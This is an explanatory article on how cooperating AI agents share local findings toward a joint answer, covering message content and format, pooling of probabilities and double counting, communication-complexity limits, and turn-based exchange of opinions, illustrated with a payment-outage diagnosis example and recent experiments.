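# Communication protocols between AI agents for sharing local findings toward a shared goal

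## What agents must settle before they can share findings

An AI agent is a program that observes, decides and acts. Today it is usually a language model that uses tools in a loop. For example, it reads a log file, runs a search on what it found there, and reads again. Several agents often work on one task while each sees only part of the evidence, so they have to tell one another what they have found to reach a joint answer. A communication protocol is the set of rules for who may send what to whom, in what form and when.

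*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes a team of agents diagnosing a failed computer system. One agent monitors network logs, another hardware sensors and a third software exceptions (the records a program writes when an operation fails). In an invented case of this kind, an online shop stops taking payments at 14:05. All three agents receive the same incident ticket, which gives that time and mentions that engineers installed new payment software at 14:00. The software agent finds that every failed payment was waiting for a database machine called db-2. The hardware agent finds that the cooling fans in rack 7 stopped at 13:58, and it also sees minor warnings from racks 3 and 12. The network agent can see which rack holds each machine, and db-2 is in rack 7. The payments failed because db-2 overheated,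 but the agents need all three findings to work that out. With only the ticket and its own logs, each agent has good reason to blame the new software.

The ticket is shared evidence, which is information that every agent in the team already holds. The three discoveries are local findings, things one agent has observed or worked out that the others cannot see unless it tells them. Agents do not necessarily know which of their information is shared. In the tasks Li and colleagues built, nobody tells the agents whether their information differs from anyone else's, and a real network agent would have no particular reason to think that the others do not know the location of db-2.

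Working systems are organized in much the same way. *Agentic Memory Enhanced Recursive Reasoning for Root Cause Localization in Microservices* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents one in which separate agents read request traces, logs and performance metrics. A consolidator merges their intermediate findings, and a lead agent coordinates the agents and produces a ranked list of causes. An orchestrator is a lead agent that divides the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. In a peer-to-peer arrangement, the agents message one another directly, without an orchestrator.

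### Why divide the work, and what it costs

The first problem with giving all the logs to a single agent is their size. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about a short word each, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The logs of a large site can easily exceed that limit.

Models can become unreliable long before the window is full, though. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model with a window of about 131,000 tokens, reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time, with each step adding about 400 tokens to the conversation. The model got 2.7% of steps wrong while the conversation was under 2,000 tokens and 71% once it had passed 36,000. Leaving out the percentage fees, which come out wrong whenever an earlier balance was wrong, hardly changes these rates (2.1% and 68%).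 But when the same model solved short arithmetic problems placed after 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose, its arithmetic was about as good as without the prose. It did follow instructions less reliably, and in a quarter of its replies it left out the answer line requested at the top of the text. The effect of a long conversation therefore depends a lot on the task, and stronger models may well stay reliable for longer.

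Dividing the work can also save time, since three agents can read three logs at once, but only if the parts can run in parallel. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with an orchestrator and four subagents on two real test failures at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. The single agent took about 40 seconds per report. The team took about 130 seconds and cost roughly twice as much, and six practitioners saw no consistent difference in quality. The order of the work probably explains some of the delay, because an agent has to know which devices took part in a test before it can search their logs.

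Rules sometimes prevent raw data from being moved, so an agent has to run where the data are and send out only its findings. In the payment case, the sensor readings might belong to the company that runs the data centre, which will answer questions about them but will not export them. Westermo chose its AI platform partly to meet data-protection requirements for its internal logs.

When work is split among agents, each agent must compress what it knows into messages. The hardware agent may have read 50,000 sensor readings, while the other agents get one sentence about them. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard theorem of information theory: a message computed from a text cannot hold more information about the right answer than the text does. A single agent that has the whole text and uses it perfectly will therefore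 do at least as well as any team working from messages about it. This guarantee no longer holds once a long text degrades the single agent's performance, and a team may then do better.

Anchan and Sen tried to measure both sides of this tradeoff. They had an agent work through twelve transactions, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once with a fresh agent that had only a handoff note. After correcting for the fresh agent's shorter context, they estimated that relying on a 137-token note reduced the chance of getting those five steps right by about 7%, and a 255-token note by about 1.5%. These figures are rough, and for a note of intermediate length the margin of error included no loss at all. On ledgers of 20 transactions, a relay of fresh agents reached the correct final balance 64% of the time, against 49% for the single agent. On ledgers of 100 transactions,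 the relay still did better but was correct only 10% of the time, against zero for the single agent.

### Five choices

A protocol has to specify what goes into a message, what form the message takes, who receives it, when agents send it, and who turns the messages into an answer. *Beyond Self-Talk*, a survey by Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), sorts existing systems by similar criteria.

The agents must first settle what kind of content to send. The hardware agent could send a raw fact ("the fans in rack 7 stopped at 13:58"), a summary ("three racks report warnings"), a conclusion ("the new software is the likelier cause") or a probability ("30% that this is a hardware fault"). Only the raw fact identifies the rack, so it is the only one the other two agents can combine with what they know. But an agent that cannot tell which of its facts matter would have to send a great many of them,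 and if every agent forwards its entire log, the team loses most of the benefit of dividing the work.

In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) studied agents' messages in 41,330 recorded discussions across five team designs and found five kinds of content: an answer, the reasoning behind it, a check of that reasoning, a reference to another agent's message, and a statement that the answer has not changed. Under every design, reasoning appeared in about 60% of messages or more, and checks appeared in fewer than half. In each discussion, all the agents saw the same mathematics, coding or general-knowledge question, so none of them had a local finding to report. A diagnosis team would need a sixth kind of content for new observations.

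Most agents write free text, which can express anything but allows vague statements like "one of the racks got hot around two". Structured fields make the sender be specific. *Talk Structurally, Act Hierarchically* (2025) divides every message into the message proper, background information and the sender's intermediate output. A template for the payment case might ask for machine, rack, time and source, which would work well except for findings that fit none of those fields. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, use a stricter form in their experiments, in which the agent picks only the identifier of a fact and a relay copies the value into the message. This prevents the sender from misquoting the value, though it can still choose the wrong fact to send.

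Agents can also exchange the numerical states that a language model computes internally, instead of text. The sender then doesn't have to put its state into words and the receiver doesn't have to read them, but the receiver must be able to interpret the numbers. *Beyond tokens* (2026) rates twelve such methods and gives nine of them its lowest mark for working between different models. An engineer who wanted to know why the team blamed rack 7 could not read these messages. Information can also pass between agents without a message, which Yan and colleagues call implicit communication. For example, if the network agent moves traffic away from db-2 and payments recover, the software agent will see the recovery in its own logs.

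The choice of recipients determines who can make the connection. The software agent might write to the network agent alone. This requires only one message, but it is useless if the software agent picks the wrong colleague. It might instead broadcast the message to every agent in the team, so nobody misses it but everyone has to read it. Direct messaging gets unwieldy as teams grow, because three peers form three pairs and ten peers form 45. With an orchestrator, each specialist needs only one correspondent, but the orchestrator has to notice that "db-2" in one report and "rack 7" in another belong together. Yan and colleagues also warn that an overloaded lead agent can hold up the whole team.

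Agents that use a shared store don't have to address messages to each other. Instead, they write to and read from a common file system, memory or board. The vehicle-software diagnosis system in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) has something close to a shared store. Its orchestrator starts several analysts in parallel and gives each the same incident record, system snapshot and chain of events. An analyst that notices a missing link can propose an addition to the chain, tagged as inferred. The tag is useful because a mistaken entry in a common record can mislead every agent that reads it.

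Agents must settle when to send their findings. If each agent reports once and then stops, the hardware agent has to decide which readings are worth mentioning before it has heard of db-2. If the agents talk in rounds, it can go back to its sensors after reading the others' first messages. Taking turns within a round lets each agent build on the previous message, but agents have to wait. If they all send at once, the exchange is faster, but some of the messages will already be out of date. Agents can also send findings only on request. For example, the software agent might ask which rack holds db-2, and the network agent would answer with one line instead of the whole wiring table. This keeps messages short, but it works only if the software agent realises that the rack is worth asking about.

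Finally, the agents must settle how the team will decide. The decision can come from the orchestrator, a judge who took no part in the search, a vote, a rule that ends discussion once enough agents agree, or a formula that combines probabilities. In the payment case, an early vote would produce a wrong answer that looked like strong agreement, because all three agents would blame the new software. One procedure that Li and colleagues tested guards against this by holding the vote after two rounds of discussion, in which each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the current favourite may be wrong.

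These choices constrain one another. If agents report only once, to an orchestrator that cannot ask questions, their messages must be much fuller than under a protocol that allows requests. A formula for combining probabilities cannot take the news about the fans as input.

### Three ways sharing can fail

Suppose the team wrongly blames the new software. Chu and Shen distinguish three possible faults and measured each separately.

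The permitted messages may not be able to convey the information needed for the decision. In their example, a customer orders a part that comes with one of two equally common connectors. One agent knows which connector the customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If they may exchange only their probability that the two match, both will truthfully report 50% whatever they have seen, and neither will learn anything. If they exchange the connector types, they can tell whether the two match. The payment team would have a similar problem if its protocol allowed only "probability of a hardware fault", because the link between db-2 and rack 7 is not a probability.

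An agent may also fail to send a finding that the messages could carry. The network agent, for instance, might report some slow connections but leave out where db-2 is. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) describes this problem in a fault-diagnosis system that divides its investigation among workers. Passing on findings was voluntary, and 98 of 554 workers passed on nothing. The next stage took their silence to mean that they had found nothing, though a worker could find something and not report it. Such omissions can greatly reduce accuracy. In tests by Li and colleagues, forcing agents built on GPT-4.1 to disclose everything at the start raised their accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%.

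Finally, the receiver may get the finding and not use it. The orchestrator has all three reports, but it misreads a machine name or gives too much weight to the ticket, and names the software anyway.

These faults all produce the same wrong answer, so telling them apart takes two checks. The first is to give all the evidence directly to the agent that decides. If it still fails, better messages alone will not correct the answer. The second is to read the messages. If the decisive fact is missing even though the format could express it, the sender is at fault. If the fact is there, the receiver is the likely cause. The distinction matters because longer discussion won't help when the format cannot express the finding, and a richer format won't help when an agent doesn't share what it found.

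Some information is lost before an agent sees it, so the agent never has the chance to make a finding it could share. In the system that Sehgal and colleagues studied, the software around the model cut a third of all tool results to a fixed length before the model saw them. One list of containers (the isolated units in which programs run) survived the cut in only 4.7% of calls. The missing text would have fit easily, since the largest prompt in the 720 runs filled less than 6% of the context window.

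Mathematical theory can prove what a given kind of message cannot carry, and written specifications show what a compliant system must exchange, but neither shows what agents do in practice. Controlled experiments show this because the experimenter knows which agent held which fact. Reports from systems in use and studies of message records show how agents behave in real work, where often nobody knows for certain what the agents could have found.

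## Theory: how much a message must carry

The hardware agent in the payment case could tell its colleagues what it saw, or send only the probability that the hardware is at fault. A probability takes up a few tokens however much data lies behind it, so sharing only probabilities would save the team a lot of reading. Depending on how the agents' pieces of evidence relate to each other, the team may lose nothing this way, or the probabilities may be worthless even if every agent calculates them perfectly. For simple tasks, one can work out which is the case with pen and paper.

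### Combining probabilities

Suppose two agents want to know whether a machine is faulty. Both have read the same inspection report, which puts the probability of a fault at 80%. Each also has a private reading from its own sensor. The sensors are 70% reliable, meaning they indicate a fault 70% of the time when there is one and 30% of the time when there isn't. Both readings indicate a fault.

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. The inspection gives odds of 80/20, or 4. A reading that indicates a fault is about 2.33 times (70/30) as likely on a faulty machine as on a sound one, so it multiplies the odds by 2.33. Each agent gets odds of about 9.33 and reports a fault probability of about 90%.

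The obvious way to combine the two reports is to multiply their odds, which gives 87, or about 99%. But both agents started from the inspection, so this counts it twice. Dividing by the inspection's odds once gives 21.8, or about 96%. That is the correct answer, the one a single agent would reach from the inspection and both readings (4 × 2.33 × 2.33). With $n$ agents the shared odds enter the product $n$ times, so they have to come out $n-1$ times:

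$$O = \frac{O_1 \times O_2 \times \cdots \times O_n}{O_S^{\,n-1}}$$

Here $O_i$ stands for the odds that agent $i$ reports and $O_S$ for the odds from the shared evidence alone.

Bordley (1982), in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments*, derived a rule of this type for panels of human experts. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, showed why it works without anyone describing their evidence. The observations cancel out of the formula for the probability given everyone's observations, leaving only the individual probabilities and the common starting point. The combined probability therefore depends on that starting point. If two agents both report 70% and started from 50%, each has seen evidence in favour, and the combined probability is about 84%. If they started from 90%, each has seen evidence against, and the combined probability is about 38%. If a protocol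 transmits "70%" without the starting point, the receiver cannot tell these two cases apart.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give three conditions for the calculation to be right. The agents must start from the same prior probability, their private observations must be independent of each other given whether there is a fault, and their reports must be calibrated. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so about 70% of the machines to which it gives a 70% probability of a fault should turn out to be faulty. In symbols, $\Pr(\text{fault} \mid \text{report} = p) = p$ for every $p$ the agent states. An agent can be calibrated even if it ignores its sensor and always repeats the inspection's 80%, provided that 80% of machines with such an inspection are faulty. The formula recovers the full answer only if each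 agent reports the exact probability implied by everything it has seen.

Averaging the agents' probabilities is right when their reports describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. For example, suppose the ticket might refer to either of two machines. One agent gives a 30% probability of a fault if it means the first, and another gives 80% if it means the second. If both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%. If the agents had instead made independent observations of one machine, starting from 50%, the combined probability would be 63%. Both figures lead to the same yes-or-no decision, so a benchmark that only counts correct decisions can miss that a system uses the wrong formula, as Tammet and colleagues point out.

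Chu and Shen measured how much double counting worsens forecasts. In their monitoring task, three agents built on Qwen3.5 models each had a sensor reading that was 70% reliable, and all three saw a shared inspection. Chu and Shen scored the combined forecasts by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, confident mistakes raise the score most, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.693. When the inspection was 75% reliable, multiplying the odds without correction scored 0.638, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. The corrected formula scored 0.398, the best score possible on that evidence.

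The independence condition is the one most likely to fail in a team of more than two. The usual cause is what Dietrich calls subgroup information, which more than one member has but not all of them. If a third agent joins the fault diagnosis and unknowingly reads the same sensor as the first, the formula counts that reading twice, because it removes only what all three have in common. The first and third agents can fix this by telling the second about the reading, which makes it shared evidence. If they can't do that, each subgroup with information in common can submit a joint probability, and a longer calculation removes the overlaps. In the worst case, that requires a report from every possible subgroup, or 1,023 reports for ten agents. Both remedies require the agents to know what information they have in common, which they often don't.

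Messages that travel in loops make the problem worse. The software agent tells the network agent that it suspects db-2, the network agent passes the suspicion on, and the hardware agent eventually reports it back to the software agent, which takes it for independent support. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) calls this data incest and traces it to agents not knowing the route a report has taken. In a simulation, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) found large calibration errors when the receiver counted reports instead of the separate sources behind them. The simulation was set up so that reports shared sources, so it shows how large the arithmetical error can get, not how often language models make it. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that telling a model to count repeated evidence only once can also make it give too little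 weight to evidence that is not a copy. It would be safer for each message to name the original source of its finding, such as the sensor and the time of the reading, so that the receiver can see which reports overlap.

### Evidence that means nothing on its own

Independence fails completely in the connector example, where both agents honestly report a 50% chance of a match. The formula multiplies odds of 1 by odds of 1, divides by 1, and returns 50%. Neither connector type is more common among matching deliveries than among mismatched ones, so each observation is informative only when combined with the other.

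Chu and Shen define a quantity, the reporting loss, that measures how much a team gives up by exchanging probabilities instead of evidence. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $S$ the shared evidence, $U$ all the private evidence, and $P^*$ the list of probabilities that the agents would report if each calculated perfectly. Then

$$\Delta_P = I(Y; U \mid S, P^*)$$

The right-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much someone who already had the shared evidence and everybody's exact probability would still learn about the outcome from the private evidence. It also equals the gap between the best average log loss achievable from the reports and the best achievable from the evidence. The gap is zero in the sensor example. In the connector example it is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, which is the entire uncertainty about the outcome. Because the definition already assumes perfect reports, the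 loss can be reduced only by changing the kind of message, not by improving the model.

Chu and Shen tested whether the reporting loss predicts real performance by building a task in which they could adjust it. Each of two agents received a sensor reading and one half of a two-part code. Either half alone was meaningless, but the two together gave a further clue, and changing that clue's reliability changed the reporting loss. They then compared pooled probabilities with the output of a model that read all the evidence. With Qwen3.5-27B, the penalty for pooling stayed within 0.020 of the predicted value across nine settings. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B matched the prediction much less closely. In one series its penalty rose from 0.150 to 0.375 while the theoretical loss fell, because it miscalculated its own probabilities and also made mistakes when it had all the evidence. The theory therefore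 predicts the loss caused by the format accurately, but a weak model's own errors can easily hide that loss.

The compatibility task is a more realistic version of the connector problem. One agent sees an order, which specifies a connector, a capacity and an operating temperature, and the other sees the specifications of the product delivered. The delivery is acceptable if the connector matches and the other two ratings are high enough. Each attribute has two possible values, which gives 64 combinations. Chu and Shen used four for development and 60 for the test. Corrected pooling got 44 of the 60 right, about as many as a program that always answered "incompatible" would, since only 18 of the 64 combinations are acceptable. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves to a language model, the model got all 60 right. With corrected pooling, three models, two from the Qwen family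 and a small Gemma, all scored exactly 44, as one would expect if the format is at fault.

Sending a probability instead of the evidence behind it saves tokens only when the evidence is long. In the monitoring task, the three raw sensor readings took 24 tokens and the probability reports took about 34.

### Asking first

If the evidence is long and the receiver needs only a small part of it, a third option is for the receiver to ask for that part. The simplest model is the lookup problem. One agent has a repair manual that lists $K$ error codes and, for each code, whether the machine needs service. Another agent knows which code the machine is showing. They need the entry for that code.

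If only the agent with the manual may speak, it must send $K$ bits so that the reader can answer any question. A manual with $K$ yes-or-no entries can have $2^K$ different contents, but there are only half that many messages of $K-1$ bits, so at least two different manuals must produce the same message. These manuals differ in some entry, and if the machine shows the code for that entry, the reader will give the wrong answer for one of them. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) use the same argument for a related problem. Kremer, Nisan and Ron proved in 1999 that the message must still grow in proportion to $K$ even if occasional wrong answers are allowed.

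If the agent with the error code speaks first, it needs $\log_2 K$ bits (rounded up) to name the code, and the reply takes one more. For a manual of $K = 1{,}024$ entries, the total is 11 bits instead of 1,024.

Asking questions doesn't make every problem easier. Suppose the network agent has a list of machines with slow connections, the hardware agent has a list of machines with warnings, and they want to know whether any machine is on both lists. This is the disjointness problem, which *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* treats as the standard hard case. In the worst case, the number of bits the two agents must exchange grows in proportion to the number of machines, however they take turns. Asking first helps when the question singles out a small part of the other agent's evidence, but here any machine might be the one on both lists.

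Chu and Shen tested lookup on 100 manuals, half with 16 entries and half with 64. The agents had 64 tokens for their messages and sent entries in the form "E017=1", a format in which a complete 64-entry manual takes 460 tokens. In the one-shot version, a fixed rule sent as many entries as would fit, normally seven, and a language model then answered, guessing if the entry it needed was missing. It was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent named the error code first, both Qwen models were right in all 100. Both methods also scored 100 in a control where the error code was visible to everyone from the start, so asking helped only because the agent with the manual did not otherwise know what to send.

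The one-shot version did slightly worse when a model chose the entries instead of the fixed rule (66 and 69 correct for the two Qwen models). The models sent fewer entries than they had room for, even though filling the space could only have helped, since they had no information about which entry mattered.

However, the advantage of asking depended heavily on the format. The experimenters also wrote the whole manual as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four entries. A 64-entry manual and the query then took about 30 tokens together, and the one-shot message did just as well as asking. Asking needs only seven bits and sending the manual needs 64, but any English sentence takes far more than either. The gap matters in practice only when the evidence is much longer than the message limit even after compression.

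With manuals of 1,024 entries, the complete hexadecimal string fitted into a limit of 256 tokens, so the reader had all the information it needed. But Qwen3.5-27B found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases when it had 4,096 tokens for reasoning. With 32,768 tokens and an otherwise unchanged prompt, it got all 25 right. Three errors are little to go on, but the rerun indicates that the reader had too few tokens for reasoning. Asking first also scored 25 of 25, with only 28 tokens of messages, but it needed three model calls instead of one and about eight times as much computation in total (some 42,600 tokens against 5,100).

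Asking first also fails if the agent doesn't ask. Gemma-4-E4B, the smallest of the three models, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, nearly always by sending a valid but empty message. It got 35 answers right, against 37 with the one-shot rule. The reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry. Qwen3.5-9B omitted the code much less often, but when it did, the final reader usually guessed with complete certainty instead of reporting that something was missing.

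The protocol was partly to blame for the errors in the compatibility task. When the agents took turns within 64 tokens, accuracy fell from 60 to 53 with the larger Qwen model and to 50 with the smaller one. The first speaker was given 21 tokens and advised to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fit in 19 tokens. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 40 of the larger model's 60 transcripts. An outside observer can't distinguish an agent that follows a badly chosen limit from one that can't tell what is important.

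All these tasks are synthetic. The agents mostly picked facts from a short list, and a relay copied the values, which removes much of the vagueness of real messages. The models are also small. The largest has 27 billion parameters and ran in compressed form. The mathematical limits apply to any model, so no future model will score above 44 on the compatibility test from pooled probabilities alone. But how often an agent forgets to ask or misreads a long string depends on the model, and there is little reason to expect the models that companies use today to fail at the same rate as Gemma.

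### Exchanging opinions in turns

In the tests with probabilities, each agent reported once, but agents can convey more with the same kind of message over a longer conversation. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents who take turns stating a probability with two who take turns naming the action they prefer. The paper follows earlier agreement theorems, which concern when agents who exchange opinions come to agree.

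Their model, chained parity, has $K$ hidden facts. Each fact $b_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Alice knows the odd-numbered facts and Bob the even-numbered ones. They have to choose between yes and no, and the probability that yes is right depends on running products of the facts:

$$p^* = \tfrac12 + \alpha_1 b_1 + \alpha_2 b_1 b_2 + \alpha_3 b_1 b_2 b_3 + \dots$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and small enough to keep $p^*$ between 0 and 1. Every term after the first contains facts from both agents, so neither agent can work out $p^*$ alone. The structure imitates a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the previous result and a new piece of evidence.

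In one example, three facts have weights 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and their values are $b_1 = +1$, $b_2 = -1$ and $b_3 = +1$. Alice speaks first. She knows $b_1$, but the second and third terms depend on Bob's fact and average out to zero for her, so she reports 70%. Bob infers that $b_1$ is $+1$, because otherwise she would have reported 30%. He uses his own fact to calculate the second term, $-0.15$, and reports 55%. Alice now knows that $b_2$ is $-1$, because otherwise Bob would have reported 85%. She calculates the third term, $-0.10$, and reaches 45%. This is the correct probability given all three facts, so the better choice is no.

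If they exchange only their preferred actions, Alice, at 70%, and Bob, at 55%, both choose yes. Alice learns nothing from Bob's choice, since he would also have chosen yes at 85%. She stays at 70%, and both repeat yes for as long as they talk. The table shows all four cases with $b_1 = +1$, and the four with $b_1 = -1$ are mirror images.

| $b_2$ | $b_3$ | Alice's first report | Bob's report | Alice's second report | Decision if they exchange only actions |
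|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 70% | 85% | 95% | yes |
| +1 | −1 | 70% | 85% | 75% | yes |
| −1 | −1 | 70% | 55% | 65% | yes |
| −1 | +1 | 70% | 55% | 45% | yes (should be no) |

The action channel therefore gives the wrong decision in a quarter of cases. Shi and colleagues prove general results for both kinds of message. When the agents exchange exact probabilities, each round adds one more term, and they reach $p^*$ after $K$ rounds. The average squared error of the forecast falls by $\alpha_k^2$ in round $k$. When they exchange actions and the first weight is larger than the second, every message repeats the first fact.

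These wrong decisions occur in a quarter of cases but reduce accuracy only slightly, because they are all close calls in which the better action has only a 55% chance of being right. Averaged over the table, agents who exchange probabilities choose the right action 72.5% of the time, and agents who exchange actions do so 70% of the time. The gap would be larger with other weights.

This result is consistent with the connector example, in which exact probabilities conveyed no information, because the theorem requires every weight to be positive. The connector example is chained parity with a first weight of zero, so Alice's first report would be 50% whatever she knew, and Bob would have nothing to build on. The theorem also requires that different facts always lead to different probabilities. Under these conditions, Bob can decode from Alice's number everything the two of them have established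 so far. He also has to wait for her number before he reports. If both had reported once, at the same time, Bob would have said 50% and the team would have got no further than Alice's 70%.

A code like this needs precise numbers. With Shi and colleagues' example weights (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on), the possible reports are about 1.6 percentage points apart after six rounds and less than one point apart after seven. Agents that round to whole percentages would then start to lose facts. Both agents must also know the weights, so that Bob can tell what 70% means. Real agents rarely have such a precise common model of their task. The theorem is best read as showing how much a probability can carry under ideal conditions.

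Shi and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on strings of 30 such facts, and the results followed the theory over five rounds. Models that exchanged probabilities kept reducing their error, while those that exchanged actions stopped improving.

### When the reports are biased

Language models do not usually state exact probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three produced figures well above the actual success rate, though the figures were still useful for ranking answers by reliability. Discussion can inflate confidence further. In the debates reported in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' confidence rose by about 5.5 points when the group's final answer was right and by about 10.5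 points, to nearly 90%, when it was wrong. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, both Qwen models did state exact probabilities, but the experimenters had told them the rates needed for the calculation.

Shi and colleagues model two kinds of bias. An agent may exaggerate or understate its own view, and it may lean towards what the previous speaker reported. If $p_k$ is the correct probability in round $k$, the agent instead reports

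$$\hat p_k = \tfrac12 + c\,(p_k - \tfrac12) + \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - \tfrac12)$$

An overconfident agent has $c$ above 1, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly it leans towards the previous report.

In the example with three facts, suppose Bob has $c = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, so he gives his own view half its weight and adds all of Alice's. Alice has reported 70%. If Bob's correct probability is 85%, he reports 87.5%. If it is 55%, he reports 72.5%. Alice expects to hear either 85% or 55%, and both of his possible reports are closer to 85%, so she concludes that $b_2$ is $+1$ whatever Bob has seen. The conversation stalls after the first fact, as it does with actions. When $b_2$ is really $-1$, she is worse off than if he had only named an action, because she now believes something false about his evidence.

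Bob's reports still differ, though, so someone with a record of past conversations could discover that 72.5% after a report of 70% really means 55%. Shi and colleagues prove that this works in general for their model. They train a second, simple predictor on conversations with known answers. It uses only the current and previous reports, and learns how often yes was correct after each such pair. With enough data it recovers $p_k$ exactly, for any positive $c$ and any $\lambda$, and the exchange again adds one fact per round. The corrected reports satisfy conversation calibration, a stronger condition than ordinary calibration, which requires them to be accurate separately for each possible previous message. If $c$ were zero, Bob would only be echoing Alice, and no correction could recover what he knew.

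The maze tests apply this to a less artificial task. Two agents must find their way through a six-by-six maze, in a game that Davidson and colleagues devised for an earlier study. Each agent sees half of the cells, they talk for four rounds before every move, and one wrong move ends the game. Small transformers trained on this task improved from round to round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. When the experimenters distorted the probabilities with the formula above, performance fell over the rounds. Correcting for both biases recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

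The evidence for ready-made language models is mixed. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on 30 mazes, ten times each. For three of the four, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging moves, or worked worse, and GPT-4.1-mini improved only slightly. When a predictor trained on 100 other mazes corrected the probabilities, every model's success rate after four rounds at least doubled.

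But part of that gain comes from the layout of the mazes rather than from communication. Every maze starts in the top left corner and ends in the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time, and a predictor trained on correct moves will learn this. To check, Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaces a model's report with 50% for down and 50% for right whenever the model favours going up or left. This rule did about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5 after several rounds. The results are good evidence that the models' raw reports were of little use, but fairly weak evidence that better calibrated reports helped the models combine their information.

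In another test, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano received their partner's full message instead of a probability, and they solved almost no mazes. GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% when it sees the whole map. In principle, the full message should have worked best, since an agent's half of the maze is just 18 cells, each either wall or path, and would fit on one line. The decisive facts fit easily in a message, so the failure must lie in what the agents chose to send or in how they used what they received. The prompt may have contributed by telling them that their moves were timed and that they should hurry. In Chu and Shen's compatibility task, by contrast, exact copies of the relevant facts led to perfect scores. Sending facts seems to work better than sending probabilities when the message is short and complete, but a corrected probability can be more useful than a long, untidy message.

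Models can also be trained to produce usable probabilities. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, did this with Qwen3-8B on questions that require several web documents. The first agent answers part of the question and passes on its answer, its supporting evidence and the probability that the answer is correct. The second agent learns when to accept that answer and when to search again. The pair got 59.0% of questions right. Hiding the probability from the second agent reduced this to 50.0%, and replacing it with a random number reduced it to 49.3%. A pair trained without any probabilities scored 47.5%, which is a fairer comparison because an agent trained to rely on a number will do worse without it.

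Much of the benefit came from calibration. In a version with two first-stage agents, Fan and colleagues removed the part of the second-stage agent's training that directly penalises inaccurate probabilities. Accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of a team that exchanged no probabilities. The usefulness of a stated probability also depended on how easily the receiving agent could check the work. When the second agent was reviewing a complete solution to a mathematics problem, hiding the first agent's confidence lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, while replacing it with a random figure lowered accuracy by more than five.

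## Theory: when speaking is worth its cost, and when agents agree

An agent with a useful message still has to decide whether to send it, because writing and reading it take tokens and the receiver may have to interrupt its own work. Researchers studied this tradeoff long before language models, using robots and software agents that they assumed to be perfectly rational. Their results describe an ideal team that experimenters can compare with real ones.

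### The decision model

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, illustrate it with two robots that have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own position but cannot see the other, and a robot that tries to move sometimes stays where it is. At every step both robots move, observe where they have ended up, and may then send a message. With messages included, the model has nine parts, where $i$ is 1 or 2 depending on the robot:

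$$(S,\ \{A_i\},\ P,\ R,\ \{\Omega_i\},\ O,\ \Sigma,\ C_\Sigma,\ T)$$

$S$ is the set of possible states, here every pair of positions. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the actions open to each robot, and $P$ gives the probability of each next state after a pair of actions. $R$ is the reward the robots share, which could be −1 for every step until they meet. $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$ are the observations each robot can make, and $O$ gives their probabilities. $\Sigma$ is the set of messages, including silence, and $C_\Sigma$ gives the penalty for sending each one, which is zero for silence. $T$ is the number of steps.

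Each robot needs one rule for choosing actions and one for choosing messages. Both may depend only on what that robot has observed and heard so far. The best set of rules maximises

$$V = E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (R_t - C_t)\right]$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and $C_t$ is the cost of the messages sent in that step.

### When talking is free

Pynadath and Tambe (2011) prove in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that a team cannot do better than to share every observation when messages carry no penalty, arrive instantly and can contain everything an agent observes. An agent that has received every observation can work out what it would have known under any other arrangement, such as silence or summaries, and act accordingly, so full sharing does at least as well. Because all the agents then have the same information, their problem is the same as that of a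 single decision-maker who sees every observation and chooses everyone's actions.

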